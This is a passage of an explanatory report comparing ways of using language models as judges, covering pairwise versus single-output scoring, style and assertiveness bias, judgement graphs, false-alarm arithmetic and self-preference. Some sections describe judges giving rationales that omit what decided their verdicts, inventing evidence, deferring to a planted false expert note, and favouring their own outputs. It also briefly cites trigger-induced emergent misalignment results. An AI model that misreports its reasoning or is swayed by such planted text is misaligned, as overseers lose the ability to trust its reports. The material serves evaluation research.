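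Forty prompts are too few to say which format is better for GPT-5. Its single-score result rose from about 21% in the large study to 79.8% here, a far bigger change than the difference between the formats. Landesberg doesn't explain the rise, but the result probably depends heavily on which prompts and answers are in the test. A developer who wants to pick the best of four replies can't assume that a format that works well on pairs will work well on four.

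### When the answers differ in style

A tie is the right verdict when two answers are equally good, but the discussion so far has treated every tie as a missed opportunity. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the case of equally good answers with 400 prompts whose formatting rules a program can check. One prompt asks how to pay taxes and requires exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the rules, then a second version that also followed them but was more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

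The judges were two Llama models and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their instructions were to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting rules, so the two versions deserved a tie:

| Judge | Ties, single scores | Ties, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% |

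The judges could declare a tie when comparing outputs but rarely did. An assertive tone most easily swayed the larger models, and the smaller ones often chose the wordier version.

Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench to test whether a change of style could reverse a judge's preference. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and had the judge evaluate both answers again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in about 9% when it scored them separately. The figures were nearly the same for all three styles and all four judges.

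This test measures how easily a judge's verdict changes, and it has no human labels showing which verdict was right. It may also favour single-output scoring. If the losing answer scores 5 and the winner 6, the new style has to raise the losing score by two points to reverse the order, since one point only makes a tie. Tripathi and colleagues say they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which should make exact ties rare. But the high tie rates suggest that they rounded the scores at some point, which would hide small effects of style.

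In another experiment, one output was known to be better because it followed all the formatting rules, while the other broke some of them. Judges did well at picking the better output with both single-output scoring and pairwise comparison, particularly when the worse one broke two or three rules. When the worse output also had an assertive tone, accuracy fell sharply for pairwise comparison but barely changed for single-output scoring.

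Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a leaderboard to sound more assertive. Those models climbed well up the ranking with pairwise comparison and moved less with single-output scoring. But a ranking that is harder to manipulate can still be wrong. The single scores had placed GPT-4 among the three lowest, although it had the highest win rates in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation of the same models.

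In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) also found that judges pick winners between nearly equal answers. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in both formats. The two answers' scores differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, yet both judges usually chose a winner in pairwise comparison. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's majority verdict for that pair.

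Part of that inconsistency is probably position bias, because Yagubyan randomly changed the order of the answers between runs. Small score gaps also don't prove that the choices were baseless, since one answer can be slightly better than another. The study has no human labels, so it shows only that a verdict of "A is better" can reflect a very small difference.

### Does comparison magnify differences?

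The two sets of results are consistent if pairwise comparison magnifies whatever difference there is between two answers. That would explain why it helped with Landesberg's pairs, which differed mostly in quality, and did harm with Tripathi and colleagues' pairs, which differed in style.

The two studies alone can't establish this, because they used different judges (GPT-5 in one, much weaker open models in the other), different answers and different standards of correctness. Strong judges might simply be better than weak ones at comparing answers.

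*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) avoids that difficulty by testing the same judges on both kinds of pair. The ordinary pairs come from MT-Bench and the chat part of RewardBench. The other 319 pairs come from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. For example, one user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists nine uses of AI, from self-driving cars to fraud detection.

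The table shows how often each judge's choice matched the human one:

| Judge | MT-Bench, single | MT-Bench, comparison | RewardBench chat, single | RewardBench chat, comparison | Deceptive pairs, single | Deceptive pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.5% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
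| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Every judge was more accurate with pairwise comparison on ordinary answers, but with single-output scoring on deceptive ones. GPT-3.5's comparisons of deceptive pairs were right only 36.1% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The RewardBench results also show that ties are not the whole reason for comparison's advantage. On that test, Jeong and colleagues averaged the single scores over their probabilities, as in G-Eval, which breaks nearly all ties. Comparison was still more accurate, by 4 to 12 points. Seeing both answers seems to give the judge useful information that it lacks when it sees only one. (On MT-Bench they used plain whole-number scores, so ties probably explain part of the larger gaps there.)

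Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain its comparisons, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, GPT-3.5 correctly described the fault in the deceptive answer but chose that answer anyway. This suggests that, at least for GPT-3.5, the error lies in how the judge weighs a broken instruction against a more attractive style.

If both of the shoe shop's replies follow the returns policy and one explains it more clearly, comparison is likely to pick the clearer one. If one reply is friendlier but wrongly promises 60 days for returns, comparison may give too much weight to the friendliness, even when the prompt includes the policy.

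The explanation doesn't account for Landesberg's stricter test, in which comparison did worse on ordinary answers. The harm on deceptive pairs may also shrink as judges improve. GPT-4o's 1.9-point gap amounts to six pairs out of 319, too few to rule out chance. None of these experiments on style or deceptive answers used a judge from 2026.

Confident AI reports that DeepEval's single-output G-Eval and pairwise ArenaGEval agreed with human annotations nearly equally well in an internal benchmark, on more than 250,000 cases each. This is a vendor's claim, and Confident AI gives no details about the cases, the judges or how it handled ties. An average over so many cases could easily hide an advantage for comparison on some pairs and for single scores on others.

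### Assess separately, then compare

Jeong and colleagues propose PrePair, a method meant to keep the benefits of both single-output scoring and pairwise comparison. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other. It then gets both answers with their analyses and chooses the better answer. This takes three calls instead of one, although the developer can reuse an answer's analysis in later comparisons.

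PrePair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained almost nothing. Asking the judge to write both analyses in a single call, with both answers in view, helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini much less, so analyzing each answer separately seems to matter. On MT-Bench, PrePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 by about three points.

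*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) independently found a similar trade-off when it tested 15 ways of comparing answers with 25 open models on four sets of human-labelled pairs. PrePair had the best average accuracy, at 67.9% against 66.2% for a plain comparison. Most of the gain came from the deceptive pairs, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.8%. On summaries written to detailed instructions, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%. When each method used its best model, PrePair ranked only seventh. It is therefore most useful with a weak judge and answers that may look better than they are.

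### Turning comparisons into a score

Comparing two replies can't show whether either is good enough to send. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025) address this by comparing each output with examples of known quality. To score a news summary for coherence, for instance, they have a model write the worst and best possible summaries of the article. The model then writes three more at levels between those two, which gives five examples numbered 1 to 5.

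The judge compares the new summary with each example and answers "better", "worse" or "similar". For each example i, the software takes the probabilities of these answers and adds

i × p(better) − i × p(worse)

to the score. If the summary is clearly better than examples 1 to 3 and clearly worse than 4 and 5, the score is 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3. The possible range runs from −15 to 15, so a developer would have to find a suitable pass mark by scoring some outputs of known quality.

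The table compares the method with G-Eval and PairS, which ranks outputs by comparing them with one another. The judge is Llama 3 8B. The figures are average Spearman correlations with human ratings, calculated among outputs for the same source text so that differences in difficulty between texts can't inflate them.

| Material | G-Eval | PairS | Comparison with written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
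| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Stories (HANNA) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The new method came first or second on each, but the differences on summaries and dialogue were small. With Mistral 7B as the judge, it beat G-Eval by only 0.03 on summaries and 0.01 on stories. Lawrence and colleagues did not test a larger judge. On the stories, G-Eval did better than PairS with both models, which is another exception to the view that pairwise comparisons are closer to human judgement.

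The method depends on token probabilities, which many current judge models don't provide. When one sampled answer per comparison replaced the probabilities, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.37 to 0.09. With 100 samples per comparison, it reached only 0.31.

It also needs five new examples for every source text and criterion. For a fixed set of 100 test questions, the shop could have a model write 500 example replies once and reuse them for each new version of the chatbot. To score live conversations, the shop would need new examples for nearly every question, bringing the total to ten calls per score.

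A reference answer gives a single-output judge something to compare with and takes less compute. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and converted the scores into preferences. On five sets of human-labeled pairs, a reference raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved less, from 80.0% to 81.7%, and did slightly worse with a reference on ordinary instructions.

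### Learning from pairs, judging one at a time

Developers can also use comparisons only while training the judge. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) did this at Huawei in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and six yes/no criteria, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination (an invented fact).

Ordinary training data for such a judge consists of single answers labelled "yes" or "no". Two answers with different labels usually also differ in topic, length and tone, so the data doesn't show which difference decided the label. To isolate that difference, a second model rewrites each answer so that it should get the opposite label, changing as little else as possible. A third model checks the rewrite by comparing the two answers in both orders. The judge is then trained both to label single answers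 and to pick the answer in each pair that meets the criterion. Once trained, it scores only one answer at a time.

After training on both labelled single answers and pairs, the judge's average macro-F1 was 90.4%, compared with 87.9% after training on single answers alone and 74.5% with no extra training. It improved on all six criteria. Training on pairs alone gave only 75.9%, so pairs were useful mainly when added to labelled single answers. Some of the 2.5-point gain over single answers alone may come from having more training examples.

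Zangooei and colleagues also report that their judge beat much larger models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash (78.6%) and GPT 5.6 (76.1%). The comparison favours the small judge, which had trained on examples from the same datasets and could learn how their labellers applied each criterion, while the larger models had only a prompt. Both larger models still beat it on the one criterion about whether a software tool received the right parameters.

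## What do the methods show about why an output failed and what risk it carries?

When a reply fails, the developer usually wants to know what to fix. Suppose the shoe shop's judge rejects Reply B, the friendly reply that offers a refund or exchange for 60 days, "worn or not". Each method would leave a different record. The wording and scores here are invented.

| Method | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
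| Single-output scoring for policy compliance | 1 out of 5 | "The reply promises 60 days, but the policy allows 30." |
| G-Eval as published in 2023 | 1.3 out of 5 | None |
| Pairwise comparison with Reply A | A is better | "Reply A gives the correct deadline and Reply B does not." |
| DAG with a policy gate | 0 | "Does the reply break the policy?" Yes, so the score is 0 |

The pairwise rationale covers only the differences between the replies. Neither reply tells the customer how to start a return, so a judge comparing them is unlikely to mention that omission.

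The path through a graph is the easiest record to count. The shop can count how many replies failed at each check over a month, whereas someone has to read and sort free-text rationales before counting them. By default, DeepEval gives the developer a score and a written reason, and it prints the path only if the developer turns on verbose mode.

A failed gate also ends the evaluation, so the path contains only the first serious fault. If a reply breaks the refund policy and reveals another customer's address, and the refund check comes first, the privacy breach is not recorded. A developer who needs a full list of faults has to run the checks separately.

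### Why a comparison can't reject both outputs

A pairwise judge can answer "A", "B" or "tie", and none of these means that both replies are unacceptable. Two replies that both make false refund promises can get any of the three answers, and so can two excellent replies.

Pairwise comparison rarely produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs whose outputs it had scored equally but whose reference scores differed.

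One remedy is to add a fourth answer for pairs in which both responses are too bad for a winner to matter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, told annotators to choose "Neither response is valid" only when both responses deserved a 1 or 2 for helpfulness. In effect, annotators score each response separately before comparing them.

A language model may not use such an option even when it should. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this in fact-checking, where a judge reads evidence about a claim and can answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". The prompt described when to answer "conflicting", told the judge not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four judges still picked a side 21% to 48% of the time. The rate was similar when the evidence was insufficient.

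The judges could often detect that the evidence conflicted. When Xu asked two of them in a fresh conversation whether it did, they said yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. Fact-checking differs from comparing outputs, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Still, a developer who adds a "neither" option should test it on pairs in which both outputs are known to be bad, though scoring each output separately avoids the problem.

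### Do judges give their real reasons?

A judge model's rationale can sound sensible and still leave out what decided the verdict. Researchers test for this by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt. If the verdict changes, they check whether the rationale mentions that detail.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as old (1950) for one and new (2025) for the other, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer was labelled "new" than when it was labelled "old". None of GPT-4o's rationales mentioned the date.

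A shift of 30 points means GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. For each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. If the rationales always included what decided the verdict, at least 15% of them would therefore have mentioned the date.

Two of the six judges often mentioned the date on these questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so disclosing the influence didn't remove it. On creative writing, they almost never mentioned the date, though their verdicts shifted nearly as much. Labels that named a human or a language model as the author also affected verdicts, and the rationales hardly ever mentioned those labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, found no acknowledgement at all.

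These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and they gave only a brief reason with each choice. An incomplete rationale may still be true, since the winning answer may really have been clearer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it received. But a developer who read GPT-4o's rationales to look for bias would have found no sign of it.

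An irrelevant label can also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare two paraphrases of the same summary. The labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. Even when false labels left the verdict unchanged, some judges reworded their explanations to fit the labels. Mistral 7B did this in about 43% of cases, while three of the other judges rarely did.

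When the researchers then told the judges that the labels were reversed, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. They changed 5% to 22% under a stricter procedure, in which they first wrote notes with quotations from the texts and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

Part of the improvement came from ties, which are the right verdict for two paraphrases. Without labels, the judges never declared a tie under the ordinary prompt but declared one in 82% to 94% of cases under the stricter prompt. Ties can't explain all of the improvement, because a third prompt, which only listed the criteria, also produced many ties without labels and still led to changes in 76% to 82% of cases after the correction. Tapwal and colleagues report no error ranges and did not test a large judge.

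### When the explanation is better than the verdict

Sometimes the judge works out the right answer and then gives the wrong verdict. In the experiment on deceptive answers described earlier, GPT-3.5 often named the fault in an answer and chose that answer anyway. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer judges, which could run code and query databases to check an agent's work.

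The researchers added a false note to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the task, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without the note. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the supposed expert and failed the agent.

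Three models sorted the overturned verdicts by cause. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges tested. In 75% of Opus 4.7's overturned verdicts and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, the judge had stated the correct conclusion before reversing it. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

A developer can catch the first kind of error by looking for explanations that contradict their verdicts. Invented evidence is harder to catch because the explanation supports the verdict, so someone has to check the explanation against the source.

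Showing a judge a note with the result of an earlier review is also risky. In Brown and colleagues' test of Sonnet, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. When they told Sonnet to reach its own conclusion and not defer to earlier reviews, those shares fell to 5% and 12%.

### A true reason may not be the one that matters

To check a rationale properly, researchers need to know what is wrong with the output. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a version of it with one planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. Seven judges then chose between the two and explained their choice.

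On 245 hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale identified the real difference ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The uncertainty ranges are very wide (11% to 78% for Gemini and 75% to 100% for Haiku), apparently because each figure comes from about a dozen rationales or fewer. The order of the judges therefore means little, but the results show that a judge can pick the right answer for a reason unrelated to the error.

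A rationale can also be true but incomplete. Reply B breaks the returns policy twice, by offering 60 days and by accepting worn shoes. If the judge's rationale covers only the 60 days, a developer who fixes only the deadline will still have a reply that breaks the policy.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three LLM judges on explanations of why requests were denied, where each request had been denied for several reasons. The judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. An explanation counted as useful if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and the ratings were a poor guide to this. A useful explanation outscored one that wasn't useful only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked instead whether those changes would get the request approved, one judge reached 97%.

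A second judge asked "Is this reason correct?" will approve almost everything. Testing the reason is more informative. The shop can change "60 days" to "30 days", leave the rest of Reply B alone, and run the first judge again. If the reply still fails, either it has another fault or the deadline didn't decide the score.

Another approach is to study the judge's verdicts and ignore its stated reasons. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarises how a judge of harmful content behaves in a short set of rules and checks the explanation on each case. The rules did better than a simpler method on the paper's measures, but people found them hard to follow and understood the judge only slightly better.

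### Should the judge explain before or after scoring?

An explanation written before the score can influence it, but not always for the better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, tested both orders on 700 chatbot conversations that experts had scored from 1 to 5. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Judge | Reason, then score | Score, then reason | Score only |
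|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

All three judges did worst when they gave the reason before the score, although Qwen3 Max's result was nearly the same when it gave no reason. The large drop for Qwen2.5 is partly due to the scale of its scores. Its Pearson correlation, which ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall, fell less, from 0.582 to 0.476.

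These results conflict with Chiang and Lee's, in which ChatGPT agreed best with people when it analysed a summary before rating it. The reasons in Sun and colleagues' test were only one sentence long, which may be too short to help. The researchers were also promoting a rival method that reads a score from the model's internal activations without generating text, so they had little incentive to find the best prompt for an ordinary judge.

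*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested how consistent judges were when they did not write their usual explanation before the verdict. It checked, for example, whether a judge's single scores and pairwise choices favoured the same answer. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent on easier material. On harder material, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly.

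The best order for the score and the reason therefore depends on the judge and the task, and a developer can test both orders on a sample that humans have scored. The order may matter less for models with built-in reasoning, since they can work out the score and the reason before writing either.

### What the path through a graph proves

In a graph, the software calculates the score from the judge's answers, so the path shows exactly which answers produced it. For example, the path can show that Reply B scored 0 because the judge answered "yes" to "Does the reply break the policy?" A rationale is not guaranteed to show what produced the score.

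The path doesn't show whether the judge's answer was right or why the judge gave it. The judge may have misread the policy or reacted to the reply's tone, and the path would look the same. The judge's explanation of its answer may be as incomplete as GPT-4o's were about the date labels. But a person who doubts the result can see from the path which question to check, and checking one reply against one rule is quick.

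The score alone may not show which path the output took. If failing either a refund check or a privacy check gives 0, the developer also has to store the answers to tell the two failures apart. If the path ends in G-Eval, DeepEval returns G-Eval's score and reason. The path then shows only that the output passed the earlier checks, and the explanation for a low score is an ordinary rationale.

### How an average hides a serious fault

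Suppose the shop scores each reply from 0 to 1 on clarity, tone, relevance, grammar and policy compliance. Reply B gets 1 on the first four and 0 on compliance. Its average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8, which is higher than that of a plain reply that gets 0.7 on everything and breaks no rule. If compliance is a gate, Reply B gets 0 overall.

Weights can't fully solve this. A breach would bring an otherwise perfect reply below a pass mark of 0.5 only if compliance had more than half of the total weight. That would work for one serious fault but not for two, because refund promises and privacy can't each have more than half.

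An average over many replies hides even more. If 10 of 1,000 replies break the policy and everything else is perfect, the overall average is 0.998 without a gate and 0.99 with one. Neither average would worry anyone who saw it on a dashboard, but a count of ten replies that broke the policy probably would.

Different risks also need separate counts. Suppose an update to the chatbot reduces rude replies from 20 to 10 but increases privacy breaches from 1 to 11. The total is 21 both times, though the second version is worse. Separate metrics would show the change. They also let the developer give each judge the relevant evidence, such as the returns policy for one and the customer's records for the other. The developer can then set a stricter threshold for the more harmful fault.

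### Scoring harm and coherence separately

The research on emergent misalignment described earlier shows why separate scores matter. Saxena counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, the same thresholds that Betley, Turner and their co-authors had used.

Here is how the rule would treat three invented answers to a question about what the model would do as world leader:

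| Answer | Alignment | Coherence | Average | Misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent plan to imprison all critics | 10 | 95 | 52.5 | Yes |
| Broken sentences with some violent words | 15 | 20 | 17.5 | No |
| A harmless reply that makes no sense | 90 | 15 | 52.5 | No |

The average ranks the broken sentences as the worst answer and gives the plan the same score as harmless nonsense. With two scores, researchers can tell whether a model has learned to behave badly or training has only damaged it.

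The coherence rule can also make a damaged model look safer than it is. If 60 of 100 answers are garbled and 20 of the other 40 are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 20% of all answers but 50% of the readable ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting the share of incoherent answers.

### When harmful outputs are rare

Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000 replies contain a harmful promise. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 9 harmful replies and about 50 good ones, so only about 15% of the replies it flags are harmful. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a judge that never flags anything.

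The false-alarm rate matters most here, because there are so many more good replies than bad ones:

| Good replies wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the flagged replies. If a member of staff needs two minutes to check each one, the 59 alarms take about two hours, which may be worthwhile to stop nine false promises. If the software blocks flagged replies automatically, it withholds good answers from about 50 customers.

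False alarms also make it hard to see improvement. If a new version of the chatbot halves the number of harmful replies to 5 in 1,000, the judge's alarms fall only from about 59 to about 54, a difference that chance alone could easily cause.

The same arithmetic applies to the misalignment results. Saxena reports that 4 of Gemma's 400 answers (1.0%) were judged misaligned without the trigger. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about four of 400 aligned answers, so all of Gemma's could be errors. Qwen had none in 400, which suggests that GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on such answers is below 1%. False alarms therefore can't explain the 22.8% that Qwen reached with the trigger.

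A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of a judge's errors are misses and how many are false alarms. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends asking for both numbers, and describes an older test in which GPT-3.5 recognised more than 95% of factually consistent summaries but only 30% to 60% of inconsistent ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 summaries were inconsistent, GPT-3.5 would catch three to six of them and wrongly flag up to 50 consistent ones.

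The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the fault was in the test. The same review reports that *LM vs LM*, a method in which one model cross-examines another about its claims, caught 75% to 84% of factual errors, and that 82% to 87% of its alarms were right. Suppose half of the claims tested were wrong, the method caught 80% of the errors, and 85% of its alarms were right. It would have wrongly flagged about 14% of the true claims. At those rates, 1,000 claims with 10 errors would produce 8 real alarms and about 140 false ones.

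A more recent comparison comes from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, where judges checked whether a model's reasoning admitted that a hint had influenced its answer. The table compares two judges with human labels:

| Judge | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 1% | 80% |

GPT-4o is only seven points more accurate than the other judge, but its alarms are more than twice as likely to be correct. The figures also imply that both judges missed most of the genuine admissions, which is not apparent from the accuracy or the false-alarm rate.

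None of these judges was used to detect harmful content, so their error rates only roughly indicate a safety judge's. In the agent study described earlier, GPT-4o detected 89% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 7%. Those failures did not involve harmful content either, but the rates are close to the invented ones above. If 10 in 1,000 replies were harmful, they would produce 9 real alarms and about 69 false ones.

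## Which errors come from the judge model, whatever the method?

All four methods call a language model, and changing the method doesn't change what that model favours or overlooks. Suppose the shoe shop's judge scores replies with bullet points too high. If the shop switches to pairwise comparison, those replies will win too often. If it builds a graph, the judge will too often classify them as "Helpful and clear". The shop may find the error harder to notice in its new place in the evaluation.

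### A preference for model-written text

Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge, scored summaries written by GPT-3.5 above those written by freelance writers, even where people preferred the freelancers' summaries. The gap was small, since all the average scores lay between 3.75 and 4.

They suggest two explanations. Good summaries are hard to rank, and the people who compared them hardly agreed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are a weak standard. Alternatively, the judge may use the same criteria for a good summary that a similar model used when writing one. In that case the bias is part of the judge's criteria, and no scoring procedure would remove it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

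### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. To allow for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did.

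The table shows six of the eight models. The average ranks are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Model | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

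Claude Opus 5 looks fairly impartial, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them much higher than they did. The study also can't show which judges were right, because the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers.

Hiding the models' names has little effect. On 200 of the questions, the average difference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt didn't help either. The judges must therefore be responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it cites.

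The bias can also be hard to see in single scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 94% of their competitors. It probably scores all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than others.

### Self-preference or uncertainty?

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, the cause is uncertainty rather than self-preference.

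Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. These are the figures for five sizes of Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions:

| Model size | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
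| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model was close to guessing. The largest made this mistake less than half as often, but about half of its remaining mistakes came from self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that stronger models were often no less biased. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other language models had judged equal in quality.

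Newer judges don't all score their own answers higher. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controls, so raw differences like these are poor evidence of bias, even when large.

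### How much does the method matter?

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared several methods using rules that a program can check, such as "no commas". Nine open models judged one another's outputs. Self-preference was clearly worst in pairwise comparison. It was milder, and about equally so, when the judge gave one overall score or answered yes/no questions.

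Judges showed slightly more self-preference when asked one yes/no question per call than when asked all the questions at once, so splitting a judgement into the small questions of a DAG doesn't remove this bias. But Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. The two results are compatible if splitting helps mainly with comparisons, where the bias is larger to begin with.

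Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge recognises its own text more easily when it sees a competing text beside it. Their results on programming tasks support a link between recognising one's own output and favouring it. When judges had identified code as their own, they wrongly passed failed tests 1.88 times as often for that code as for unrelated models' code. The ratio was 0.72 when they hadn't identified their own code.

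GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on programming, at 20. This exaggerates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so the ratio compares error rates that are mostly very small. The errors in its code may also be harder to spot than those in a weaker model's. Among outputs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15, except in the easiest group, where GPT-5 never wrongly passed its own code.

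On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, which could change the order of two closely matched models. Criteria that describe a fault were more prone to self-preference than those that describe a merit, which is a concern for a gate based on the question "Does the reply break the policy?"

If the shop compares chatbots built on models from two companies, it should use a judge from a third. If it compares two versions of a chatbot built on the same model, any self-preference should apply to both and largely cancel out, though it could still make the judge too lenient towards both.

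### Length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the numbered lists in a set of answers without adding information, then put the reworded items in front of the originals. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 nearly always preferred the padded answer, while GPT-4 rarely did.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with Shi and colleagues' study of position bias, Soumik ran similar tests on five judges from 2024 and 2025. In one test, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means the judge had no preference, and 1 means it always chose the formatted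 or longer answer.

| Judge | Formatting | Length |
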